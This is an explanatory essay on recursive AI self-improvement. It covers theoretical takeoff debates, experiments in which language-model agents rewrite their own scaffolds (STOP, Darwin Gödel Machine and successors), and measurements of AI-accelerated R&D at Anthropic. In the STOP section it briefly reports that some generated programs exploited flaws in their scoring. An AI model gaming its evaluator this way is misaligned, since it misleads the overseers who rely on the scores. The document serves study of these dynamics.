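Here λ measures how much extra researchers help, and equals 1 if doubling their number doubles their output. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate keeps rising, and if λ is smaller, growth is slower than exponential. However, the model starts with AI that already does research as well as a person, so it can help forecast what might happen after that point, but not whether self-improvement takes off earlier.

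### Yudkowsky's slow start

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, did not expect a weak program to improve itself all the way to high intelligence, because a program that understands little about complex systems will understand little about itself. He called self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". He thought an AI would start by improving small parts of its own code, using simple measures of success from its programmers. It might run out of improvements it could see and then have to wait for the programmers to make it smarter. At this stage, people would do almost all the important work.

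Later, an improvement might make the AI clever enough to see a new set of improvements, which would reveal more. Yudkowsky expected progress to speed up sharply if this could continue without people. In 2013 he argued from human evolution that large gains in intelligence do not always require exponentially more effort, since going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* does not seem to have taken much more natural selection than the step before it. Humans then developed farming, science and computers with roughly the same brains. He argued that an AI should grow faster than we did because it could use its discoveries to redesign its own equivalent of a brain.

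This is a reason to doubt that returns must diminish, but it is weak evidence about any particular AI. Yudkowsky himself calls this version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection worked on brains, and engineers working on neural networks may face quite different difficulties.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the *crossover* as the point after which a system's own work contributes more to its improvement than people's work does. In the simple model, the crossover comes at k = 0.5, well before k = 1. If people make one improvement and the AI makes all the further improvements that follow from it, the total is 1/(1 − k). People made only one of these, so the AI's share of the total is k. With k = 0.9, the AI makes 90% of the improvements, but progress still dies out if people stop contributing. Evidence that an AI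 does most of the work on its successor therefore doesn't show that the process would continue without people.

Yudkowsky also considered that many self-improving systems might get stuck at the same point. He imagined programs with less general intelligence than a mouse that were very good at programming and made long chains of improvements before stalling. The programs might all lack one ability that was also very hard for evolution to produce, though people might take the stall as evidence that self-improvement has a permanent ceiling. The evolution from mouse-like ancestors to humans took only about 50 million years, so he thought it unlikely to contain a second obstacle of that kind. If he was right, the first system to get past the sticking point might advance quickly. Yudkowsky did not have much confidence in this argument, but it shows why a plateau below human level is ambiguous evidence.

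### Does it take a programmer to improve a program?

A sceptic in an old online discussion of EURISKO argued that self-improvement is irrelevant until AI has reached human level by other means. The sceptic reasoned that any serious AI program is the best work of skilled programmers, so the program would need to be at least as intelligent as they are to make a major improvement to itself.

The argument treats improving a program as a single task that a system can either do or not do. But programmers stop when they run out of time or money, leaving many small improvements untried, and finding one of these takes much less ability than writing the whole program. Optimising compilers, for example, have been improving on the work of skilled programmers for decades, despite having almost no general intelligence. An expert can sometimes beat a compiler on a short piece of code that has to run very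 fast, but compilers can optimise millions of lines that nobody would have the patience to tune by hand.

The sceptic could reply that a compiler makes the program faster without changing its design. This is true, and it suggests a weaker argument, that systems below human level can make useful edits but their return factor stays low. That argument is much harder to refute, and it is compatible with Yudkowsky's account of the early stages.

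Another reply, which Yudkowsky made in 2002, is that a system might be as good as a programmer at programming while remaining worse than people at most other things. People did not evolve to write software, and he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who has to place one dot at a time. We recognise a face at a glance because part of the brain is specialised for vision, but we have to reason our way through code. Yudkowsky proposed giving an AI a "codic modality", a sense for code comparable to our sense of sight. Such an AI might outdo human programmers well before it matched their general intelligence.

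The sceptic also objected that a new version could never be fully tested, because its main purpose is to build the next version, which must in turn build another. Someone replied that the old version could give the new one difficult programming problems whose solutions are easy to check. This avoids the endless chain, but it assumes that a system that is good at ordinary programming problems will also be good at improving AI. That is plausible for small changes to a scaffold, but less so for a new training method, where most of the difficulty may be in deciding what to try.

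### Christiano's gradual alternative

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, doubts that self-improvement will start at a special threshold. In 2018 he argued that before any AI is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. People will use the mediocre version as soon as it is worth using, so AI research will already be moving faster by the time the great version arrives.

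In 2022 he gave a fuller version of the argument. Making AI better is one of many jobs that people do, and he saw no reason why AI should be unusually good at it. By default, he expected AI to surpass people at AI research at roughly the same time as at other work. His rough guess was that AI would be better than people at between 15% and 60% of tasks before it was better at AI research. He also expected research to speed up over several years, because people would keep doing the parts that AI did badly.

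Christiano also questioned the codic modality. The systems that were starting to write useful code in 2022 wrote it in much the same style as human programmers, with the same tools. He expected AI to do research by taking small steps and trying many things, with a lot of human oversight.

He did not think k = 1 would be an important event. He expected k to be above 1 long before any dramatic acceleration, while progress was still slow by human standards. Part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky may be about what k measures. If k counts only the improvements an AI makes to itself, it could have been close to zero in 2022. If it counts everything people and machines do to advance AI, it was arguably above 1 already, because one advance regularly led to others and the field showed no sign of levelling off. In that case, an AI could take over the work gradually, and nothing unusual would happen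 when its own return factor passed 1.

Christiano assumes that AI research is a typical job, but AI companies know this job better than any other and gain a great deal by automating it. They can also check much of the work by running it. These are reasons to expect them to automate AI research earlier than his default, even if AI systems have no special sense for code.

### Improvements that everyone shares

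The economist Robin Hanson has long argued with Yudkowsky about whether one system could pull far ahead of the rest. As Yudkowsky describes Hanson's view, any single AI will be small compared with the world economy, and most of its improvements will come from thousands of companies and researchers who make small advances and sell or publish them. Yudkowsky notes that Hanson has not confirmed this summary. But Hanson also expected very fast growth eventually, predicting in 1998 that machine intelligence would make the world economy double every one to twelve months.

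Both could be right about different things, because the return factor for a single system can differ from the one for the whole industry. Suppose one improvement leads to 0.1 further improvements in the same system and 1.0 in other systems that copy or build on it. The return factor for the whole industry is then 1.1, and progress keeps growing. But a system working alone would have a return factor of 0.1, and its total gain would be only 1.11 times the first improvement. Self-modification in the strict sense would contribute little, even though AI as a whole was improving rapidly.

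Which picture is more accurate depends on how easily improvements move between systems. Yudkowsky expected early AI designs to be so different that code from one would be little use in another. Language models have turned out to be more alike. A new tool or prompt for one coding agent often works with another model, and researchers publish many of their methods. But leading companies keep some of their best methods secret, and a company with a large lead could use them to improve only its own systems.

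### Soares on opaque networks

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, took part in the same 2022 exchange as Christiano. He still expected AI to improve suddenly at some point, but he no longer thought that self-improvement had to be the cause. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but humans crossed some threshold that let them develop science and technology. An AI might cross a similar threshold through ordinary training. Soares thought that he and Yudkowsky had probably confused this threshold with the one for self-improvement.

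He also thought large neural networks were poor candidates for self-modification. A network with billions of weights is so hard to understand that rewriting it might not be worth the trouble. It would be easier to start with a "clean" design whose parts an AI could understand and rewrite. Self-modification might then matter only after the most dangerous period was over, though his best guess was still that it would play some part.

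This is a good argument against an AI editing its own weights one at a time. It is much weaker against changes to the scaffold or the training code, which language models can read. Editing the training code is also an indirect way to change the weights. An AI can change the data or the training method and measure the result, as human researchers have done for years to improve neural networks without understanding most of what goes on inside them.

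Another participant in the exchange defended the idea of a sudden jump. People learned astronomy, biochemistry and economics within a few centuries without evolving separate brain machinery for each, so an AI that could do one science should soon be able to do the others. So far, AI abilities have been less closely linked than this argument suggests. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could solve nearly all the research-level problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but it could not do Epoch AI's routine research to the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

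### Does coding ability track general ability?

If AI systems were worse at coding than at other work, as they were in 2007, self-modification would come late, as the sceptic claims. If coding improved at the same rate as everything else, systems would become good at rewriting themselves at about the time they reached human level, roughly as Christiano expected. If coding were well ahead of other abilities, self-modification could come much earlier.

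By late 2026, AI systems are much better at coding than at many other tasks, so Yudkowsky was right that an AI could become a strong programmer before it matched people in general ability. His explanation has held up less well. Language models learned to program from vast amounts of human code, and they work with human programming languages and tools, as Christiano described. Code is also unusually easy to check, because a computer can run it and compare the output with the correct answer. This gives developers an easy way to train models on programming, which they lack for tasks such as judging whether a research question is worth asking.

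However, improving an AI system takes more than coding, and the parts that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. Suppose that half of the work is writing code and the other half is choosing experiments and interpreting them. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, which is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, the job would be only twice as fast. The models that Hong and colleagues tested were weakest at choosing and interpreting experiments.

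A system can make useful changes to its own code long before it can sustain the process alone. Useful changes require code the system can read, enough programming skill to edit it, and a test that distinguishes better versions from worse ones. None of these requires human-level intelligence, and each comes in degrees, so there is no reason to expect a sharp threshold. Sustaining the process, which takes a return factor of 1, is much harder because the system has to keep finding worthwhile changes after it has made the obvious ones.

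It is harder to say whether this second point comes before human level. A system with poor judgement can partly make up for it by trying many ideas and keeping those that work, which is easier when each experiment takes little compute. An agent can test hundreds of small changes to its scaffold, but nobody can afford to train a leading model from scratch hundreds of times to compare ideas.

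## What happened when language models were set to rewrite their own scaffolds?

Since 2023, researchers have given language models the code of their own scaffolds, let them propose changes, kept the versions that score well and repeated the process, without changing the models' weights. Scores on programming benchmarks have risen, in some cases more than doubling. It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from recursion, where a better agent also makes better edits, because an editor that never changed could also find good scaffolds if it tried enough of them.

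### STOP, an improver that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an *improver*. Its inputs are a piece of code s that attempts some task, a utility function u that scores such code, and a language model L. The improver asks the model for several better versions of s, scores them with u and returns the best one, s′:

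s′ = I(u, s, L).

An improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself. To do this it needs a way to score improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues call the *meta-utility*. They run the improver I on a set D of ordinary tasks and average the scores of the solutions it returns:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)),

where the sum covers every task in D. In each round, the current improver rewrites its own code to raise this average:

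I_new = I_old(û, I_old, L).

Suppose solutions from the first improver score 60% on average. The model might suggest a new improver that keeps its three best attempts and builds on all of them. If solutions from the new improver average 65%, it replaces the first and does the next round of rewriting.

The main test was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program sees strings of ten bits, each labeled odd or even according to the number of ones in certain hidden positions. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the correct labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. With GPT-3.5 it fell, and only 3 of the 25 runs gained at least 3%. The score also fell with Mixtral, an open-weight model, but more slowly, partly because many of its edits were harmless, such as better documentation.

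With the original improver, GPT-3.5 scored 65% and GPT-4 scored 61%, mainly because GPT-4 tended to write elaborate solutions that ran out of time. GPT-3.5's higher score did not make it better at improving the improver. Its ideas were often sensible, but it implemented them badly. In one case it wrote an improver that made random replacements in each line of code with a small probability. If each line has a 1% chance of damage, a 10-line solution stays intact about 90% of the time, but a 60-line improver stays intact only 55% of the time. An edit like this can therefore look harmless on short puzzle solutions and still ruin the improver when it works on itself.

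Zelikman and colleagues also took one of the better GPT-4 improvers and ran it on five new tasks without further changes. It beat the original improver on all of them, by margins ranging from 1.5 points on an assignment problem to 54 points on a logic problem. GPT-4 had mostly rediscovered general search methods, such as keeping several candidates at once or taking fewer risks as time runs out. Some of these methods resembled scaffolds that researchers published after the model's training data ended in 2021.

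The tasks were small puzzles that a computer can check in seconds, and a few of the generated programs raised their scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The main comparisons were with simpler ways of using GPT-4, so they do not show how much of the effect came from self-editing rather than from repeated editing by the original improver.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, did make that comparison, using a complete coding agent on realistic tasks. Their system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one. Each round has four steps:

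1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random. Agents with high scores have better odds, and so do agents with few working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent implements the feature in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts more tasks, up to 200 for the most promising agents.

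A new agent does not have to beat its parent to stay in the archive. This helped, because two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

In the first benchmark, SWE-bench, the agent has to fix real problems in open-source Python projects by editing their code. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. The second, Polyglot, contains programming exercises in several languages, and the score on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

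The changes behind these gains were ordinary. The starting agent could only view or replace whole files, while its descendants could view selected lines and replace short pieces of text. Later versions made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately started with a bare agent, which left plenty of obvious improvements to find. The best agent on SWE-bench roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent checked by the benchmark's maintainers, but fell short of the leading proprietary ones.

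Only 51.3% of the agents these edits produced kept the basic ability to edit code. The system could continue despite so many failures because it discarded broken agents and went back to the archive.

Selection also makes the winner look better than it is. In the Polyglot run, the best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks the system used to compare agents, but only 30.7% on the full set of 225. The system had picked that agent for its score on those 50 tasks, which was partly luck. The starting agent, which had not been selected this way, scored about 14% on both sets.

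### How much of the gain came from recursion?

Zhang and colleagues ran several altered versions of the system on SWE-bench. In one, the starting agent made every edit, so improvements to the agents could not improve the editing.

| Version | Which agent makes the edit | Which agent it edits | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | The parent itself | Any agent in the archive, with better odds for good and little-explored ones | 50% |
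| Always the best | The parent itself | The highest scorer so far | 39.7% |
| Fixed editor | The starting agent | Any agent in the archive, as in the full system | 39% |
| No archive | The parent itself | The latest version that still works | 23% |

The starting score was 20%, and the full system gained 30 points. The fixed editor gained 19 points by trying many changes and building on the ones that worked. Self-editing therefore accounts for the other 11 points, or about 37% of the full system's gain.

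Self-editing also did little unless it was combined with many parallel lines of descent. Without the archive, agents that edited themselves gained only 3 points, because one bad edit left all the later ones with a worse starting point. When the system always built on the best agent so far, self-editing agents did about as well as the fixed editor with a broader search.

These figures give a crude estimate of the return factor, k. If the fixed editor's 19 points represent the improvements that would have happened without recursion, and recursion multiplied them by 1/(1 − k), then 1/(1 − k) = 30/19 and k ≈ 0.37. This is far below 1, the level at which the process could keep going by itself.

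The estimate is very uncertain. Each score comes from at most 200 test tasks and has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the difference between scores has a standard error of about 5 points. The true effect of recursion could be anywhere from 1 to 21 points, which corresponds to a k between almost zero and 0.7. Repeating the experiment would narrow the range, but one run took about two weeks.

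Eighty rounds may also understate the effect, because the fixed editor made most of its progress early and then slowed down, while the full system kept improving. If that pattern had continued, recursion's share of the total would have grown. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have produced further gains.

### Did the better scaffolds help other models?

A new scaffold might be better for any model, or it might only make up for the weaknesses of the model used in the search. Zhang and colleagues tested which was true by putting other models into the finished agents.

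On SWE-bench, the improvements found using Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried over well to other models. Switching from the starting scaffold to the evolved one raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19% to 59.5% and that of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23% to 33%.

On Polyglot, where o3-mini had attempted the tasks during the search, the improvements hardly carried over to other models. With the evolved scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%, about three more tasks out of 225 in each case. These gains are too small to support the claim that the improvements are general, though Zhang and colleagues count them as further evidence for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher with the original scaffold than o3-mini did with the evolved one. The most likely explanation for the small gains is that the search had mostly fixed difficulties that o3-mini had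 with the starting tools and the Claude models did not.

This matters for forecasts of recursive self-improvement, which depend on gains accumulating. If a new model can already do what an improved scaffold made possible for the old one, that part of the gain disappears when the model is replaced, and the search has to start again from a higher baseline. The SWE-bench result shows that this does not always happen, and that a stronger model can sometimes get more out of a scaffold than the model that designed it did.

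### Choosing better parents and editing the editor

Later systems mostly changed how the search chooses agents, or how much of the process the agents can edit. Robeyns and colleagues' Self-Improving Coding Agent, from the same year as the Darwin Gödel Machine, let the best agent so far do each round of editing. The "always the best" version in the table imitates this method.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (Wang and colleagues, 2026) is based on the observation that a good coding agent does not always have good descendants. It chooses parents by the combined record of an agent and all its descendants (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Mendel Gödel Machine*). Suppose agent A has solved 12 of its 20 tasks, but A and its descendants together have solved only 40 of 100. Agent B has solved 10 of 20, but B and its descendants together have solved 65 of 100. A system that compared only individual scores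 would favour A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B. It chooses partly at random, so agents whose families have few test results can still be picked.

This approach casts doubt on an assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is that an agent that gets better at programming tasks also gets better at improving itself. GPT-3.5's results in the STOP experiment had already cast doubt on it.

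Live-SWE-agent (2025), by Xia and colleagues, starts with a minimal scaffold and writes new tools for itself while working on a single software problem, instead of evolving over generations. Liu and colleagues compare this to prompting a model to reason step by step, which spends more computation on a single answer, whereas the evolutionary systems change what every later agent inherits. Live-SWE-agent can adapt to a project without weeks of preparation, but its improvements last for only one task, so they do not build on each other.

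In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can rewrite their own tools and workflow, but people wrote part of the procedure that decides what to change next, and the agents cannot edit that part. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a version without this restriction, which combines the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the edits into one program that the system can modify in full. This makes self-improvement possible in fields other than programming. An agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers, for example, does not become better at editing code as a result, so it needs a separate way to improve its editing. The system still keeps the archive and tests new agents.

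In their work on optimisation algorithms, Yu and colleagues used an editing agent that could also edit its own instructions. In one run, its 4th edit brought the score from 0.877 to 0.920, where 1 is perfect. Several later attempts did no better, so the agent added rules to its instructions about what counts as a new idea. At the 63rd edit, it told itself to check systematically whether earlier changes had been real innovations or only adjustments to settings, and gave the other agent two new directions to try. The score then rose to 0.971.

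Yu and colleagues did not run a version in which the editing agent had to keep its original instructions, so their experiment shows that self-editing is compatible with good results, but shows little about how much it contributed to the jump. The 63rd attempt might have succeeded without the self-edit, since the 62 before it had shown what did not work.

### Is the bottleneck writing the edit or choosing it?

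Most of these systems show the editing agent one failed task at a time. A single failure can be misleading, since it might come from a general weakness in the agent or an oddity of the task. Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine adds two kinds of comparison. In one, the agent looks for a common pattern across its own attempts at several tasks. In the other, it compares its attempt at a task with that of an agent from a different lineage, ideally one that succeeded.

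In one run, for example, two early agents failed an exercise about attacking queens on a chessboard. A descendant of one of them learned to read the tests before writing any code and to use the exact names, values and error messages they required, and it solved the exercise. The system later showed this success to an agent from another line that had failed, which adopted the habit and solved the exercise too.

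Liu and colleagues use a simple model to show why comparisons should help. In it, a scaffold has 100 parts, and each task uses five. If one faulty part makes the agent fail a task, a random guess among the five has a 20% chance of identifying it. If the same faulty part causes failures on two tasks, those tasks share that part and, on average, only (5 − 1)²/(100 − 1) ≈ 0.16 others. Guessing only among the shared parts raises the chance to at least 86%. Real failures often have several causes, so the true advantage is surely smaller.

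The Mendel and Huxley systems used the same frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the same budget of 200 task attempts and 24 edits. On a sample of Polyglot tasks, Huxley raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%, and Mendel raised it to 93.2%. Mendel's agent then solved 210 of the 225 tasks in the full set, so unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, it did just as well on tasks outside the sample.

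On 60 tasks from SWE-bench, the gains were smaller. The score rose from 68.3% to 73.3% with the Huxley system and to 78.3% with the Mendel system, which solved three more tasks than Huxley. The scaffolds also improved other models' scores, and the Mendel scaffold raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45% to 75%.

Scores probably vary considerably between runs by chance. When Liu and colleagues removed the comparison between lines of descent, the Polyglot score dropped to 74.6%, below that of the Huxley system, which compares neither lines of descent nor an agent's own attempts. Comparing an agent's own attempts is unlikely to do harm, so a difference of a few points may be chance. The 15-point gap between the two full systems is harder to explain by chance.

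Liu and colleagues also tried Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model that specialises in programming but is weaker at general reasoning. Its score on the SWE-bench sample rose 8.4 points, from 33.3% to 41.7%, compared with 10 points for the model with stronger general reasoning. They conclude that self-improvement depends heavily on diagnosis, because an agent has to work out why it failed before it can write a useful edit.

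This comparison is much weaker than it sounds, because the gains differ by only one task out of 60. The reasoner gained six tasks (10 points) and the coding specialist gained five (8.4 points). Under the Huxley system, the specialist gained one more task than the reasoner. The reasoner does look better by the share of its initial failures that it fixed, which was 6 out of 19, compared with 5 out of 40 for the specialist. But it also outscored the specialist by 21 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, so it was not simply a better thinker and a worse coder. One passage in the paper gives the reasoner's final score as 61.7%, which would be below its starting score, although the tables consistently give 78.3%.

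The Polyglot experiment is better evidence for the same conclusion. The gain rose from 27 points to 42 when only the information available for diagnosis changed, while the model and its coding ability stayed the same. This suggests that progress now depends more on choosing the right edit than on writing it. In 2023 the problem was at least partly the reverse, since GPT-3.5 had reasonable ideas but could not turn them into working code. Coding ability has improved enormously since then.

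If that is right, a model with excellent coding skills but mediocre judgement would improve itself less than its coding scores suggest. But Liu and colleagues got much of the benefit of better judgement by showing the same model more informative evidence.

### Does a frozen model set a ceiling?

All these systems keep the weights frozen, and it seems natural that the model must eventually limit what any scaffold can achieve. Zhang and colleagues say that their system has this limitation. Bobadilla-Suarez gives the argument a precise form. Let V be the quality of the system's work, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let V* be the highest quality that the frozen model can reach with any scaffold it is able to build. If the system starts at quality V₀ and gains η₁ in the first round, η₂ in the second and so on, then

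η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ V* − V₀.

For example, if a system starts at 0.2 and its ceiling V* is 0.7, all its future gains add up to at most 0.5, so it can gain 0.05 or more in at most ten rounds. New tools can keep the gains coming for a while, but only a change to the weights or the design of the network can raise V*.

The arithmetic is sound, but we can't use it to locate the ceiling. Every percentage score has a ceiling of 100%, so the argument is interesting only if the model's own ceiling is well below that and close enough to matter.

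In principle, a scaffold can do much more than its model alone, because it is an ordinary program that can call a theorem prover, build up a library of solved problems or run a huge search. Given unlimited time and a reliable test, a scaffold that tried every possible program would eventually find a solution if there was one, however weak the model was. In practice, time is limited and a better model needs far fewer attempts, so any ceiling depends on both the model and the budget. A scaffold could also train a new model and switch to it, but then the weights in use would no longer be frozen. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a next step for their system.

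The experiments show that a system's scores can level off below the best its model can achieve. The Huxley system's score of 77.9% might have looked like the limit for a model of that size if Liu and colleagues had run no other system. The same model reached 93% on the same budget once the system used its test results better. That is higher than the score of GPT-5, a leading model from 2025 that Liu and colleagues believe to be about 117 times as large.

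Bobadilla-Suarez's own data are similarly ambiguous. When coding agents revised their solutions to 55 software problems over four rounds, the gains shrank towards zero, but the remaining unsolved problems were also harder. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed between saved versions fell steadily. Programmers showed the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed, so the decline can occur without frozen model weights.

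Adding more agents does not fix a weakness they all share. Bobadilla-Suarez compared 30 agents built from one family of models and found some problems that none of them solved. On each of 23 of the 55 problems, more than half of the agents failed, so a majority vote would have been wrong. Choosing the best answer from a group can reach the level of its best member sooner, but cannot exceed it.

There is better evidence that the choice of model affects results well before any absolute limit. Putting Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the Darwin Gödel Machine's finished scaffold raised the scaffold's score from 50% to 59.5% without further search. Bobadilla-Suarez also cites a 2026 experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it went along. This worked better than human-designed procedures with a strong model, but worse with a medium one. Together with GPT-3.5's failures,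 this suggests that a model needs a certain level of ability before it benefits from more freedom to edit itself.

Yu and colleagues' results are an exception. They tried five models from different companies, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4, and the final scores all fell between 0.952 and 0.967. The choice of which code the agents could edit made more difference. When the agents could not change the neural network that steers the optimisation algorithm, the score was only 0.904. All five models may have been good enough for this problem, and scores so close to 1 leave little room for differences.

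### Does any of these loops accelerate?

In an accelerating loop, later rounds would yield more than earlier ones for the same effort. Rounds in these experiments are short enough that the acceleration would be noticeable. The Mendel system made 24 edits in about 40 hours in its Polyglot run, and the Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 in about two weeks. If each edit counted as a round and k were 1.1, the gain per round would double roughly every seven edits, or within a day or two at these speeds.

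None of the experiments shows growth like that, although benchmarks are a poor way to detect it. A score cannot keep doubling when the maximum is 100%, and the last few tasks are usually the hardest. Harder benchmarks would help, and so would directly measuring how well an agent improves programs. Researchers could give an early and a late version of an agent the same budget to improve a new program, and see whether the later version's advantage keeps growing with each generation.

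Two surveys from 2026 review the wider field, including systems that update their weights. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the scaffold as faster and easier to undo, while changes to the weights consolidate gains more slowly but more stably. They also say that a system that improves itself without people needs its own dependable way to tell good changes from bad ones. This problem has persisted since EURISKO, which relied on Lenat to throw out its bad rules.

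Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimisation is not in itself recursive improvement. On the evidence so far, systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. But existing studies do not establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement".

Wu and colleagues identify feedback quality, interactions between updates, and independent validation as the three main constraints. The Darwin Gödel Machine illustrates the need for independent validation, because its Polyglot score fell by seven points on tasks that hadn't been used to select the agent. Interactions are harder to deal with, since two edits that each help separately may interfere with each other. The number of pairs to check grows with the square of the number of edits, from 45 pairs after 10 edits to 3,160 after 80. Unless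 agents get better at predicting which edits will conflict, this alone could slow a self-improvement loop as edits accumulate.

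## How much are AI systems changing the code that produces AI?

A better scaffold can improve a model's performance, but a company that wants a better model usually has to train one. Leading AI companies now have their existing models write much of the code for that work, while researchers decide what to build. Anthropic has published figures on the extent of this practice, and an outside group examined Anthropic's internal records in 2026.

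### How much of the code does Claude write?

In May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released an early version of Claude Code, its coding agent.

The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It probably understates Claude's share of the writing, because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include files that ordinary software generated. It also leaves out scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's leaders, who count those, have put Claude's share at 90% or more.

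However, the codebase also contains products such as the claude.ai website, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the training code Claude wrote. The figure also counts a line of routine bookkeeping the same as a line that changes how a model learns, and it doesn't reflect who decided what the code should do.

The typical Anthropic engineer also added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

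By a rough calculation, eight times as much code could make AI research only about 1.7 times as fast. Suppose that code and researchers' other work matter equally, so that researchers' output is proportional to √(code × other work). If the other work stays the same, eight times the code gives √8 ≈ 2.8 times the output. But AI research also needs computing power for experiments. If that matters as much as researchers' output and stays fixed, the pace of research rises to only √2.8 ≈ 1.7 times its earlier level. If half of the new lines are padding, it rises to only 1.4 times. The equal weights are guesses, but under most reasonable assumptions the pace rises far less than the volume of code.

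People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work, so surveys of staff do not settle the matter. Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, and the median answer was that they got about four times as much done with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would have without AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In an earlier trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

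### How much of the research does Claude lead?

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a measure of AI's role in research and development, using a scale devised by Epoch AI. At level 0, AI has no part in the work. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved.

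Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to place its own work on this scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the August work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

"Leads" suggests more independence than the definition requires. A task can count as led by Claude even if a researcher decided the problem was worth solving, described it in a paragraph and judged the answer. The 26% is also a share of the work, and a company could hand over a quarter of its research without progressing much faster if the remaining tasks limit its pace.

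In one of Anthropic's own tests, Claude has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The goal and the score are fixed in advance, so Claude doesn't have to judge what is worth doing, which is the remaining difficulty.

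Another test measured judgement more directly. Anthropic found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn in a real investigation, and asked Claude models for the next step without showing them what happened afterwards. A separate copy of Claude, which could see the outcome, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

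### METR's estimate of the speed-up

None of these figures shows whether Anthropic's models are improving faster. METR worked with the company from mid-August to late October 2026 to find out, and published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and data on computing power, and interviewed about 15 staff members.

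The main public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), a result quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had therefore made about two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This was more than many specialists had expected. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

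Faster progress could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that Anthropic did not simply start increasing its training compute more quickly. It estimates that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI has added 0.8, which is 40% of current progress. That is a little below Bostrom's crossover of 50%. If the true pace is 3, AI's share is 53%, and if it is 1.3, the share is 18%.

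Even the 40% overstates what AI does by itself. Most of it comes from researchers who use Claude as an assistant, and METR attributes little of it to fully autonomous work.

A rival explanation for the acceleration is that people found a better way to train models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four public measures in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025. Both explanations could be right if reasoning models started the acceleration and AI assistance has since become the larger cause.

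As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, METR also acknowledges weaknesses in its measurements. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving less on other work. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought, and because typing up experiments 12 times faster does not make the whole company 12 times faster.

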